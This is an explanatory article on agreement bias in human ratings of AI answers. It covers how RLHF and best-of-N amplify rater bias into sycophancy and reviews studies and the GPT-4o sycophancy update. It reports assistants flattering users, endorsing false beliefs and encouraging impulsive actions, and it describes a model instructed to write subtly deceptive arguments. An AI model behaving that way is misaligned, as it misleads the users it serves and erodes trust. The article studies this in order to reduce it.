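# Raters who want to be right: motives, incentives and feedback design against agreement bias in human evaluation of AI

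## What agreement bias is and how training on ratings enlarges it

Agreement bias is the tendency of people who rate AI answers to prefer an answer because it agrees with the user, or with themselves, more than its correctness warrants. Companies train AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude partly on human ratings, so biased ratings can make an assistant more sycophantic, meaning that it endorses the user's stated or implied view at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. For example, if someone asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise and adds that they think it does, the assistant may wrongly tell them that they are basically right.

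Engineers can try to reduce agreement bias by changing the training data or the training objective. Another approach is to find or motivate raters who would rather be right than feel affirmed, and to present answers in a way that helps them see that a correction benefits them. Whether this can work depends on how ratings affect the model's behaviour, and the arithmetic is fairly simple.

### From a comparison to a changed assistant

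To build an assistant, developers train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection, then fine-tune it on example conversations so that it answers questions instead of continuing them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually comes next. A rater, who may be a paid annotator, an expert, a volunteer or an ordinary user, sees a prompt with two candidate answers and marks the better one.

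Training needs far more verdicts than people can supply, so developers fit a second model to the comparisons. This reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score. The usual way to fit it is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that answer A beats answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

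Equal scores give a 50% chance that a rater prefers A. If A leads by one point, the chance is 73%, and if it leads by two, 88%. Inverting the formula converts votes into a score gap. If a share $P$ of raters prefers A, the fitted gap is the log-odds, $\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$, so a 60–40 split gives a gap of $\ln 1.5 \approx 0.405$.

The assistant then practises. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for straying too far from the starting model. If the algorithm solved this problem perfectly, the result would be

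$$\text{new probability} \;\propto\; \text{old probability} \times e^{\beta r}$$

where $r$ is the answer's score and $\beta$ is the optimization strength, a dial for how hard training pushes toward high scores. The score sits in an exponent, so a mild preference among raters does not have to stay mild: doubling $\beta$ squares the factor by which training favours one answer over another.

### Defining the bias on mixed pairs

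Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the bias an exact form. They start from prompts that convey a false belief, either outright ("I believe climate change is a hoax") or through the framing of a question. The possible answers to such a prompt fall into two groups, those that endorse the belief and those that correct it. A mixed pair takes one answer from each group. For every mixed pair, take the share of raters who prefer the agreeing answer and convert it to log-odds; then average over pairs, weighting each answer by how often the starting model would write it:

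$$B = \text{average over mixed pairs of } \ln \frac{P(\text{agreeing answer wins})}{P(\text{correcting answer wins})}$$

Raters have an agreement bias on that prompt when $B$ is above zero. The bias has no political or topical direction. The same raters can show it on prompts from two people with opposing views, provided each person is mistaken about something and the raters side with both.

This definition does not fit every case. When the user is right, no answer can be both a disagreement and a correction, so no mixed pair exists and a preference for agreement is just good judgment. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) build their measurement around this point in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta. Their grader first labels each claim as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, value-based or unverifiable, and then judges whether agreement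 was appropriate. They also warn that a dataset full of valid claims may reward agreement for the right reason and still teach a model to agree more generally. On contested or value-laden questions, nobody can say which answer is the correction, so $B$ has no clear meaning, although an assistant can still flatter people on those questions.

Suppose raters reject a true correction because it is curt and seems rude. $B$ still rises, because it records which answer won and not why. This is not agreement bias in the strict sense, but the reward model learns only from the votes. $B$ can therefore fall either because the raters changed or because someone wrote better corrections, and the effect on training is the same.

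Agreement bias is easily confused with three other things. Yes-saying in surveys (acquiescence) is the habit of ticking "agree" whatever the statement says, so a yes-sayer will endorse both a claim and its opposite. A choice between two answers has no "agree" option to tick. The habit could inflate thumbs-up votes on single answers, but it would do so for flattery and correction alike. Agreement between raters is a statistic that measures how often people reach the same verdict, not whether the verdict is sound. If 95% of raters pick the flattering answer, agreement between them is high, and the log-odds of picking flattery are 2.94. Over-trust in machines means accepting an answer because a computer produced it. A computer produced both answers in a mixed pair, so over-trust gives no reason to pick either. Outside comparisons, over-trust can even work against agreement bias, since an over-trusting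 user will accept a machine's correction that another user resents.

### Why the sign of the bias decides

Light training changes each answer's probability roughly in proportion to how far its score lies above or below the average score for that prompt. The agreeing answers therefore gain probability as a group exactly when their average score exceeds that of the correcting answers. If the Bradley-Terry formula describes the raters well, the score gap within each mixed pair equals the log-odds of the votes, and the average gap equals $B$. This gives the central result of Shapira and colleagues, that light training raises sycophancy on a prompt when $B$ is positive and lowers it when $B$ is negative.

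In the simplest case, there is one agreeing answer and one correcting answer, and the starting model agrees 30% of the time. If 60% of raters prefer agreement, the reward gap is 0.405. Training at strength 1 multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5, which raises the share of agreeing answers from 30% to 39%. Training at strength 5 multiplies the odds by $1.5^5$, about 7.6, and the share reaches 76%. If a better rating design reduces the share of raters who prefer agreement from 60% to 45%, the reward gap becomes negative, and training at strength 5 lowers the share of agreeing answers from 30% to 14%.

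| Raters preferring the agreeing answer | Reward gap | Agreement at strength 1 | Agreement at strength 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | +0.405 | 39% | 76% |
| 55% | +0.201 | 34% | 54% |
| 50% | 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 45% | −0.201 | 26% | 14% |

A rater design therefore has to bring the log-odds on mixed pairs below zero, which means raters choose the sycophantic response less than half the time. A design that cut that share from 60% to 55% would look like a success in a study of raters, but training would still push sycophancy from 30% to 54%. If the share fell below 50%, to 45% for example, harder training would reduce sycophancy.

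Shapira and colleagues show that the shift also depends on the model's starting point. It scales with the share of agreeing answers multiplied by the share of correcting ones, so training shifts a model only slightly if it almost always corrects. With 60% of raters favoring agreement and strength 5, a model that began by agreeing 1% of the time would reach only about 7%.

Best-of-N, another way to use a reward model, amplifies small biases more. The system generates N drafts and keeps the one with the highest score, so only the ranking matters, not the size of the gap. In the two-answer example, if the agreeing answer scores even slightly higher, the system agrees whenever at least one of the N drafts does. With five drafts, that happens 83% of the time.

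### How a majority count misleads

Shapira and colleagues prove that counting votes without taking logarithms can give the wrong result. Agreeing answers may win nearly every comparison and still receive the lower average score, because a few lopsided losses produce very negative log-odds.

Suppose the starting model has ten equally likely ways of agreeing. Raters prefer nine of them to the correction 60–40, but the tenth is so absurd that 99 raters in 100 reject it. Agreement wins 54% of the votes, yet its average log-odds is −0.09, so light training makes the model less sycophantic. By the paper's formula for stronger training, the effect reverses once the strength passes about 0.1, because training soon eliminates the absurd answer and leaves the other nine. A model that began by agreeing 30% of the time would agree 75% of the time at strength 5.

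The reverse case should worry anyone who designs ratings. Suppose nine agreeing answers lose 60–40 and the tenth, a persuasive one, wins 99 times in 100. Correction then gets 54% of the votes, which makes the raters look reliable. But the average log-odds is +0.09 in favor of agreement, and at strength 1 the model already agrees 82% of the time, nearly always with the persuasive answer. Training favors the best-scoring answers, so the raters' verdicts on the most convincing flattery affect the result much more than their verdicts on average flattery.

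Real votes need not fit the Bradley-Terry formula, and when they don't, $B$ and the score gap can differ. Shapira and colleagues construct a four-answer example in which $B$ is +0.316 but the fitted reward slightly favors correction (−0.066). They also show that the difference cannot exceed $\varepsilon / (\delta(1-\delta))$, where $\varepsilon$ is the average error of the fitted win rates on mixed pairs and all the win rates lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. If win rates run from 10% to 90% and the model is off by two percentage points on average, this margin is 0.22. A 60% vote for agreement gives a $B$ above the margin. The improved 45% vote gives −0.20, which falls just short of the margin in the other direction, so a cautious designer would aim lower than 45%.

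### What the reward models showed

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreeing answers above correcting ones. They took questions from three standard question sets, TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and AQuA, and added pressure from the user. Some prompts suggested a wrong answer ("I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure"), and others challenged the assistant after it had answered ("I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"). For each prompt, the team instructed a model to write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers, then scored all 128 with public reward models that other groups had fitted to human comparisons. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. This proportion barely changed across three reward models with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and it was slightly higher under the "Are you sure?" challenge.

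The reward leaned toward correction on most prompts, so the remedy only has to deal with the large minority on which it leaned toward flattery.

The team then split the prompts by whether the reward model leaned toward agreement and applied best-of-N to answers from a different model. As N grew, the share of sycophantic picks rose on prompts where the reward model leaned toward agreement and fell on the others. This result was partly built in, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the winners. But it also shows that a lean measured on answers one model wrote to order carried over to answers another model wrote freely. The team also compared that second model with a version that had gone through full reinforcement learning and found the trained version more sycophantic.

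The study has considerable limits. The reward models it tested are small and public, while companies often use much larger private ones. The instructions used to generate agreeing and correcting answers may also have made the agreeing answers encouraging and the correcting ones stern, so some of the measured lean toward agreement could reflect higher scores for warmth. One of the three example prompts printed in the paper asks for the assistant's favourite colour, which does not involve a misconception. The theory assumes unlimited comparison data and perfect optimization. The experiment measured only reward model scores, so it shows that models fitted to human ratings often lean toward agreement, but only the theory links that lean to the raters.

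*One Bias After Another* (2026) also reports agreement bias, using a similar test in which the user suggests a wrong answer. Every reward model tested favoured the wrong answer more than 24% of the time, and the worst did so 63% of the time. When the researchers tried to edit the bias out of the reward models, they could not reduce agreement with wrong users without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing some other problem. This is a reason to fix the ratings, because editing the reward models afterwards seems to remove useful signal.

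Results from a company's own training run are more mixed. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined the reward model behind Anthropic's assistant Claude 2, which Anthropic had fitted to human judgments of helpfulness and AI judgments of harmlessness. Some forms of sycophancy grew during reinforcement learning. The assistant's feedback on a text moved further toward the user's opinion of it, and the assistant more often repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. Best-of-N with the same reward model reduced the repeated mistakes and the echoing of wrong answers, but reduced them less than when a request for truthfulness was added before every dialogue the reward model scored. A reward model that favors sycophancy on some prompts and penalizes it on the rest would produce these mixed results.

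### How much of sycophancy passes through ratings

Sharma and colleagues also noticed that their assistant was sycophantic before reinforcement learning began. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) followed this up by running three sycophancy benchmarks on three small open models, using the copies their developers had released after each training stage. After fine-tuning on example conversations, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they would show after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four.

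This is the strongest evidence against treating raters as the main cause. But Yang and colleagues acknowledge that frontier models wrote a sizable portion of the example conversations, and those models had been through preference training themselves, so rater bias may have entered through them. They also found that preferred answers scored higher than rejected ones on an internal marker of sycophancy in all three model families. Still, preference training looks like a minor contributor in these models.

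Better ratings could still help, because ratings can lower sycophancy that came from somewhere else, as the 45% row of the table shows. Sharma and colleagues similarly argue that if Claude 2's reward model had strongly penalized sycophancy, reinforcement learning should have trained the behaviour out, which it did not. The case for better raters rests more on the ability of ratings to reduce sycophancy than on their role in causing it.

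Some sycophancy may not come from this mechanism. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes preference data in which preferred and rejected answers agreed with users about equally often. Models trained on such data still varied in sycophancy depending on which other models had written the answers, an effect that a mixed-pair test on the raters would miss. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) explains factual sycophancy differently, as an excess of a useful behavior. It proposes that models revise their answers in light of whatever the conversation contains and give the user's opinion too much weight. In its experiments, when a user and an outside source backed different wrong answers, models chose the source's answer more often, which a tendency to seek approval would not produce on its own.

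Removing human raters does not guarantee an end to agreement bias either, though Shapira and colleagues read their results as support for feedback from rules or AI systems. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted a reward model to the preferences of an AI guided by Anthropic's published principles for Claude. Those principles discourage sycophancy, but the reward model still gave it a positive weight.

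Shapira and colleagues write that eliminating human bias at the source is "often infeasible". They propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that endorses a false belief, just large enough to stop training from raising sycophancy. In the two-answer example, the penalty is 0.405, the size of the reward gap, and agreement stays at 30%. But the penalty needs a detector that can identify both agreement and false beliefs, and training will tend to make the model exploit the detector's mistakes. The paper does not test the proposal in training. The penalty is also designed to keep sycophancy at its starting level, whereas better ratings could reduce it.

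### Validation and self-agreement

Two raters can vote for the same sycophantic answer for different reasons. In the muscle-into-fat question, one rater knows that muscle cannot turn into fat but picks the agreeing answer because it seems kinder to the person who asked. Shapira and colleagues describe this as a preference for answers that feel supportive or save the user's face, and a rater can have it without sharing the user's belief. It works through validation, the reward a person gets from having their view, conduct or self-image affirmed. Here the rater is protecting that reward for the user. Another rater shares the user's belief that muscle turns into fat and picks the agreeing answer because it looks correct, which is self-agreement.

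The second rater may care a great deal about accuracy but is mistaken. Paying for accuracy or appealing to conscience will do little for this rater without better knowledge, a source to check or time to check it. The first rater already has the knowledge, so it is more useful to change that rater's motive, the instructions or the way the correction is written.

Which remedy works better depends on the mix of raters, as some invented figures show. Suppose 40% of raters share the user's misconception and pick the agreeing answer 90% of the time, while the other 60% know better but still pick it 40% of the time. Together they pick it 60% of the time, as in the worked example. If a campaign makes the knowledgeable raters stricter, so that they pick it only 25% of the time, the total falls to 51%, which still fails the test. If informed raters instead replace the misinformed ones, and nobody's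 motives change, the total falls to 40%, which passes. The ranking reverses in a pool where only 10% of raters are misinformed and the informed ones pick the agreeing answer 55% of the time out of kindness, for a total of about 59%. Replacing the misinformed raters then leaves the total at 55%, which fails, while the strictness campaign lowers it to about 32%, which passes.

These situations look the same in an aggregate vote. To distinguish them, a study has to record what each rater believed before seeing the answers, and few rating forms include that question. Both sources are present in one person when the user who holds the mistaken belief does the rating, and Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest in that case. Some distortions in ratings come from neither source. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes that strain from sustained rating work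 shifts verdicts whether or not an answer endorses anyone's belief.

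## How strongly people favour agreement when they rate AI answers

Researchers have estimated the strength of agreement bias by analysing the human comparisons that companies already use to train AI models, and by running experiments in which people rate flattering and unflattering answers. Most of the estimates are modest. They are hard to compare with the threshold in the previous section because only one of the experiments below had people choose within mixed pairs.

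### The lean in existing preference data

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 comparisons from hh-rlhf, a public dataset in which crowd workers picked the more helpful of two answers for Anthropic. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more empathetic, funnier or closer to the user's beliefs. They then used a regression to estimate how much each feature raised an answer's chance of being picked, with the other features held equal. The regression predicted 71.3% of human choices outside its training data, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data, so the 23 features probably capture most of what a reward model could use.

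Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of which answer people preferred, although an authoritative tone sometimes mattered more. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred. Even the strongest features changed an answer's chance of winning by only about six percentage points, so an answer that matched the user's beliefs would beat an otherwise equal one at most about 56% of the time.

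Unlike the regression, Bhattacharjee and colleagues' analysis of hh-rlhf and two other datasets separated users who were right from users who were wrong. The team used a language model to score how strongly each answer agreed with the user. They then subtracted the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the less agreeable answer from the share in which they preferred the more agreeable one. A positive gap means raters leaned toward agreement.

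| Dataset | Raters | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf | Crowd workers imagining they wrote the request | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Ties were the most common outcome in all three datasets. Without the ties, raters chose the more agreeable answer 59% of the time in both hh-rlhf and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment.

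Raters in hh-rlhf leaned strongly toward agreement on valid factual claims and weakly on invalid moral claims, which is roughly what sensible raters would do. So part of the lean toward agreement that Sharma and colleagues found in that dataset was probably good judgment. The Chatbot Arena results are more worrying because voters there leaned furthest toward agreement when a user's moral or interpersonal claim was invalid. Their overall lean also rose from 7.8 points in low-stakes conversations to 16.3 in high-stakes ones, while in hh-rlhf it fell from 12.5 to 2.9.

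The raters' roles may explain this contrast. Arena voters judge answers to their own questions, while the Community Alignment annotators were helping to build a dataset about diverse values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest something similar. But the datasets also differ in their topics and in the models that wrote the answers, so the contrast is only suggestive. The grader also matched the majority of human labels on only 92% of a 299-item check, and errors at that rate could easily hide or create a gap of one or two points.

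An earlier analysis with ELEPHANT, a benchmark for social sycophancy (excessive protection of the user's self-image), found a similar pattern. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report that preferred answers were more socially sycophantic than rejected ones in four datasets, but the differences were small. ELEPHANT checks whether an answer validates the user emotionally, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's premise. Yang and colleagues note that it needs no correct answer for comparison. That makes it useful for evaluating personal advice, but some of the validation it counts as sycophantic may be deserved.

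### Choosing between a correction and a convincing falsehood

Sharma and colleagues also ran the one experiment with mixed pairs. They collected 266 misconceptions and sorted them into eight difficulty levels by the probability Claude 2 assigned to each being true. The easiest level includes "climate change is a hoax", and the hardest includes "all rocks are solid".

For each misconception, a model wrote one paragraph refuting it and another defending it. To make the defence as persuasive as they could, the team told the model to deceive people subtly and applied best-of-N selection to 4,096 drafts. The paper describes no such selection for the refutations. Five crowd workers then read each prompt with its two answers and had to choose the better one without checking outside sources, which gave 1,330 verdicts in all.

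The workers usually chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. The paper shows their rates only in a chart and gives exact percentages only for Claude 2's reward model. For the hardest misconceptions, that model scored the falsehood above a full correction 45% of the time. When the correction was a bare sentence with no explanation, such as "That seems wrong to me", the model scored the well-argued falsehood higher for 95% of all the misconceptions.

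The workers' mistakes probably had little to do with wanting validation, because the misconception belonged to an imaginary user. The workers lacked expert knowledge and were reading persuasive prose with no way to look anything up. Some may have shared the misconception, which would be self-agreement, and others may have been fooled.

The results at the hardest level also call for some caution, because Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that a few of their misconceptions may be true. They rated a statement as harder the more Claude 2 believed it, so true and half-true statements would tend to collect at the hard end. One statement there is "vegan diets can prevent chronic disease", and a worker who sided with the user on it was not obviously wrong.

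The same experiment gives a rough idea of how much sycophancy better judging could remove. The team instructed the model to deceive, drew 4,096 drafts from it and had different judges pick the best. For the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the drafts picked by Claude 2's reward model were still sycophantic. With an ideal judge that always picked a truthful draft if one existed, the figure was about 25%, the share of cases with no truthful draft. Perfect judgment would thus have removed about two-thirds of the remaining sycophancy in this deliberately extreme setup.

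### Rating an assistant that takes your side

People often ask assistants about conflicts that no reference book can settle, such as a quarrel with a flatmate. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied such conflicts in three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States.

The first two experiments used four posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Forum users had judged each poster to be in the wrong, while GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Participants imagined being the poster and read one reply, which either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with an assistant over eight rounds. The flattering version of the assistant was realistic, in that it endorsed users' actions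 about as often as commercial assistants do.

A preprint with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives detailed ratings for the first experiment and the live chat. In both, participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to use the assistant again. They also trusted it 6 to 9% more, depending on the experiment and on whether they were asked about its competence or its morals. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports a quality advantage of 9 to 15% across all three experiments in the published paper.

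Each participant saw only one kind of reply, so the ratings give only a rough estimate of how often people would favour the sycophantic one. In the live chat, the sycophantic assistant's quality rating averaged 0.46 points higher on a seven-point scale, and the margin of error implies a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If the ratings were bell-shaped and the groups equal in size, a randomly chosen user of the sycophantic assistant would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen user of the other one about 59% of the time. That is close to the 60% in the previous section's worked example, although people comparing two answers side by side might choose differently.

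Cheng and colleagues also found that the flattery raised participants' belief that they were in the right by 62% and 43% in the two imagined-conflict experiments and by 25% in the live chat. It reduced their willingness to apologise or make amends by 28%, 21% and 10%, respectively. The first experiment varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the second varied whether participants believed it came from an AI or a person, but neither significantly changed these effects on judgment.

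Tone did affect how people rated the assistant, which matters more for the design of ratings. In the preprint, a sycophantic reply in a machine-like style raised people's wish to return by 0.83 points, but a warm style cut that advantage by 0.57 points. For moral trust, meaning belief in the assistant's honesty and goodwill, the advantage was 0.61 points, and the warm style eliminated it with a reduction of 0.63. The first reduction was only just statistically significant, so neither figure is firm. Still, they suggest that a friendly tone may make people less likely to rate a correction badly, even though it does little to protect them from flattery.

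The second assistant in the live chat had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user had done. Some participants must have behaved well in the conflicts they described, and they had good reason to give a low rating to an assistant that condemned them. Part of the 9% is therefore a penalty for unfair criticism. As The Decoder points out, the study had no truly neutral condition that could separate that penalty from a reward for flattery.

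### A more accurate assistant with lower ratings

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four personas of one model, GPT-5.4-mini, which they created by changing its standing instructions. One put accuracy before agreement, one was mildly sycophantic, one was strongly sycophantic, and the default was an ordinary assistant with no special instructions.

The researchers first tested the personas without human participants. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, a simulated user repeatedly pushed for a wrong answer. The accuracy-first persona ended with 81.9% of its answers correct, compared with 59.6% for the default, 44.7% for the mildly sycophantic persona and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic one. All four scored between 53% and 55% on a general knowledge test without pressure, so the gaps on TruthfulQA came mostly from how easily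 the personas yielded to pressure rather than from differences in knowledge.

In the first of two studies with people recruited through Prolific, an online platform, 200 participants each discussed stronger content moderation, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics with one persona. After statistical adjustment, the accuracy-first persona scored lower than the default on five-point scales, by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. It also scored lower than both sycophantic personas on respect and satisfaction, even though it was instructed to remain respectful.

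However, neither sycophantic persona scored significantly higher than the default, which had the highest average satisfaction and trust. In separate tests, the default already sided with users' stated opinions 72 to 80% of the time.

Participants marked down an assistant that argued with them, but this doesn't show that they preferred false answers. The accuracy scores came from TruthfulQA, while the participants discussed policy questions with no agreed answer. Naveed and Fain acknowledge this, and also note that their instructions changed tone and agreement together. The arguing assistant may have had some effect on participants' thinking, because their confidence in their opinion fell in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first persona, compared with 3.6% for the default. However, the overall test for that outcome narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple comparisons,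 and people changed their opinions about equally often with every persona.

The second study used a task in which criticism was more likely to help. Another 198 participants wrote two emails, one complaining about the wrong headphones and one about a noisy neighbour. They drafted each email alone, got feedback from their persona at least twice, and revised it. An AI grader that wasn't told which persona had helped then scored the first and final drafts from 0 to 5. Scores rose by an average of 0.24 points with the strongly sycophantic persona and 0.34 with the accuracy-first one, the smallest and largest gains, but final quality did not differ significantly between personas once the researchers accounted for the first drafts. People with the accuracy-first persona added about 15 words per email, while the others added 7 to 9.

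Naveed and Fain describe no step in which writers saw a score or any other measure of their own improvement. They also report ratings of respect, satisfaction and trust only for the policy discussions. The writing study therefore does not show whether people would think better of a critical assistant if they could see that its criticism had helped. Even if writers had seen their gains, these were too similar to show much of a difference.

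### When flattery lowers the ratings

Yu and Rau (2026) found in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* that flattery can backfire. They wrote replies to work and personal conflicts at five levels of validation: critical, neutral, affirmative, sycophantic and hyper-sycophantic. Affirmative replies support the user politely but within limits, while hyper-sycophantic ones glorify the user's view. Two groups of about 500 people read the scenarios and rated the replies.

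Trust and perceived competence rose from the critical level to the neutral or affirmative level, then fell once the replies became sycophantic. This fall was clearest in work scenarios. Perceived warmth also generally peaked at the affirmative level, but in personal relationship conflicts it rose again for the most extravagant flattery.

This is partly consistent with the other experiments. Cheng and colleagues compared replies that took the user's side with replies that said the user was wrong, and the latter are close to Yu and Rau's critical level. Naveed and Fain's accuracy-first persona was also on the critical side, and their default was already quite agreeable. If ratings rise with moderate validation and fall with excess, both studies would find that people prefer support to criticism. But the strongly sycophantic persona should then have scored clearly below the default, and it did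 not. With only about 50 people per persona, Naveed and Fain could have missed a modest drop, but not a steep one.

Whether people notice the flattery may explain the rest. Yu and Rau's participants answered questions in the same sitting about whether the assistant was "just telling me what I wanted to hear" and whether its praise seemed exaggerated, which would put most people on their guard. In the preprint by Cheng and colleagues, participants described the sycophantic assistant as objective or fair about as often as the other one. In the published paper, flattery had a stronger effect on those who thought its source was objective. People seem willing to penalise flattery when they recognise it, but they often don't recognise it in ordinary conversation.

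Raters probably also favour agreement because they dislike bluntness. Naveed and Fain found their largest gap on respect, which is about manner more than content, and Yu and Rau's participants found critical replies the least warm. But bluntness cannot explain the whole preference, because Sharma and colleagues' workers sometimes preferred a falsehood to a reasoned correction addressed to somebody else. None of these studies varied correctness, tone and awareness of flattery separately, so how much each contributes is unknown.

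Together, these results are fairly encouraging for the design of ratings. The most extravagantly flattering replies did not win everywhere, so people do not simply love flattery. A correction that loses because it is harsh, or because raters do not notice what is wrong with the competing reply, might win under better conditions.

### Thumbs-up data and the GPT-4o update

Ratings from ordinary users have contributed to one public failure. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

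In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it trains its models partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers, and that in this update it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. OpenAI was more specific in its second explanation, saying in passages quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* that the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs data. It still considered this signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but said that "these changes" had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal.

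*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that some of OpenAI's testers felt the model was slightly "off". OpenAI launched it anyway, partly because users had responded well in A/B tests, which give different versions of a product to different groups. The testers had instructions to look at tone and style, but none specifically about sycophancy.

The episode is weaker evidence than an experiment. OpenAI changed several things at once and blamed their combined effect, so outsiders can't tell how sycophantic the model would have been without the thumbs data. But the account is consistent with Cheng and colleagues' finding that people rate an assistant more highly after it takes their side. It also shows how this preference can mislead a company both in training and in the test meant to catch the problem. The Decoder reports that Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft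 manager, said developers had deliberately trained for sycophancy after users reacted badly to honest assessments of their personality.

### What the raters were trying to do

Much of this evidence comes from people rating how an assistant treated them, as with the thumbs buttons, Chatbot Arena, the live chats about real conflicts and the policy discussions. Such ratings are useful for predicting how users will react to a product, but they are a poor guide to how a paid annotator would judge the same answers on someone else's behalf, because the annotator has less self-image to protect and often knows less about the situation.

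The questions also gave people little reason to aim for accuracy. Cheng and colleagues asked how good the reply was and whether participants would come back, and Naveed and Fain asked about respect, trust and satisfaction. A person can answer these questions sincerely without considering whether the assistant was right. Sharma and colleagues had a correct answer for each pair, but they only asked workers which response was better. Cheng and colleagues paid participants in their first experiment $2.50 for a 12-minute survey, and Naveed and Fain paid about $20 an hour. Neither paper describes a bonus for sound judgment.

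Few studies of AI ratings have varied the rater's motive, and none of the experiments above did. The contrast between Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment comes closest, but the datasets differed in too many other ways to attribute the contrast to the raters' aims. A cleaner test would be to show the same mixed pairs to two groups of similar people, asking one group which answer they like and the other which answer is right.

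## Does wanting to be right make people judge more accurately?

Wanting to be right helps people judge more accurately, mainly when they already know the answer or could work it out. It helps less when they sincerely believe something false. In experiments on political facts and news headlines, small payments for correct answers reduced partisan bias by roughly 30 to 60%, and in one experiment a written request for accuracy worked about as well. All of this evidence comes from outside AI, and no published study appears to have varied how much raters want to be accurate while they compare an assistant's answers.

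### Wanting to be right and wanting to have been right

Psychologists call reasoning motivated when a wish about the outcome affects how a person thinks. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) distinguishes accuracy goals from directional goals. A person with an accuracy goal wants to reach the correct conclusion, whatever it is. A person with a directional goal wants to reach a particular conclusion, such as that their party has run the economy well. A rater's wish for validation is a directional goal.

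Kunda proposes that people with a directional goal try to build a case that would convince a neutral observer, and accept the conclusion they want only if they succeed. The bias comes from how they search for evidence. For example, students who want to believe they will do well may recall more of their past successes than of their failures. They will still feel objective, because they don't notice that their search was one-sided.

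Two hypothetical raters, Maya and Tom, both say they care about the truth. Last month each chose an answer claiming that the Great Wall of China is visible to the naked eye from the Moon. Today the question comes up again, and one answer repeats the claim while the other explains that the wall is only a few metres wide, far too narrow to see from that distance. Maya picks the correction and is glad to have learned something. Tom remembers hearing the claim from a teacher, decides the correction is pedantic, and picks the answer that matches his earlier choice.

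Tom isn't lying, and he may not realise he is defending himself. But unlike Maya, who wants to find the right answer, he has a directional goal, because he wants to conclude that he was right last month. Nobody could have seen this difference in their work before the correction appeared, since both could be careful and sure of their own honesty.

Welcoming corrections is also an imperfect sign of an accuracy motive. A rater who accepts every correction will accept false ones, and a rater who rechecks an old verdict and keeps it may have good reasons. To tell Maya from Tom, one would have to show each of them sound and unsound corrections of their earlier verdicts.

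Kunda explains that researchers usually create an accuracy goal by making the consequences of a wrong judgment more serious without making any particular conclusion more attractive. A bonus for every error a rater finds would not create an accuracy goal, because raters would want to find errors. Penalising raters for contradicting their earlier verdicts in a quality check would be worse, since it would give Maya a reason to behave like Tom.

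### The argument for motivating raters

The argument has three premises:

1. Raters often know the correct verdict, or could work it out from what they know.
2. A wish for validation, for themselves or for the user, keeps them from giving it.
3. A stronger accuracy motive outweighs that wish.

If all of these are true, strengthening the motive to be right improves the ratings. But raters may be misinformed. They may also know enough but judge wrongly because they rush, in which case motivation would help even though a desire for validation wasn't causing the errors. Or they may want so much to be kind, or to feel affirmed, that no affordable bonus would change their ratings.

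Validation and self-agreement are hard to tell apart by watching people judge. Research on motivated reasoning faced the same problem. Kunda recounts that critics in the 1970s could explain every apparent case without motives, because a self-serving conclusion might have seemed more plausible given what the person already believed.

Experimenters can avoid this problem by changing only the motive. They can pay a random half of the participants for correct answers, which gives those people a reason to be accurate but no new information about the questions. Less bias in the paid group then suggests that motive caused part of the bias, provided that people did not look up the answers. The bias that remains is harder to interpret, because it could come from sincere belief or from a motive too strong for the payment to overcome.

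### When payment changes the answer

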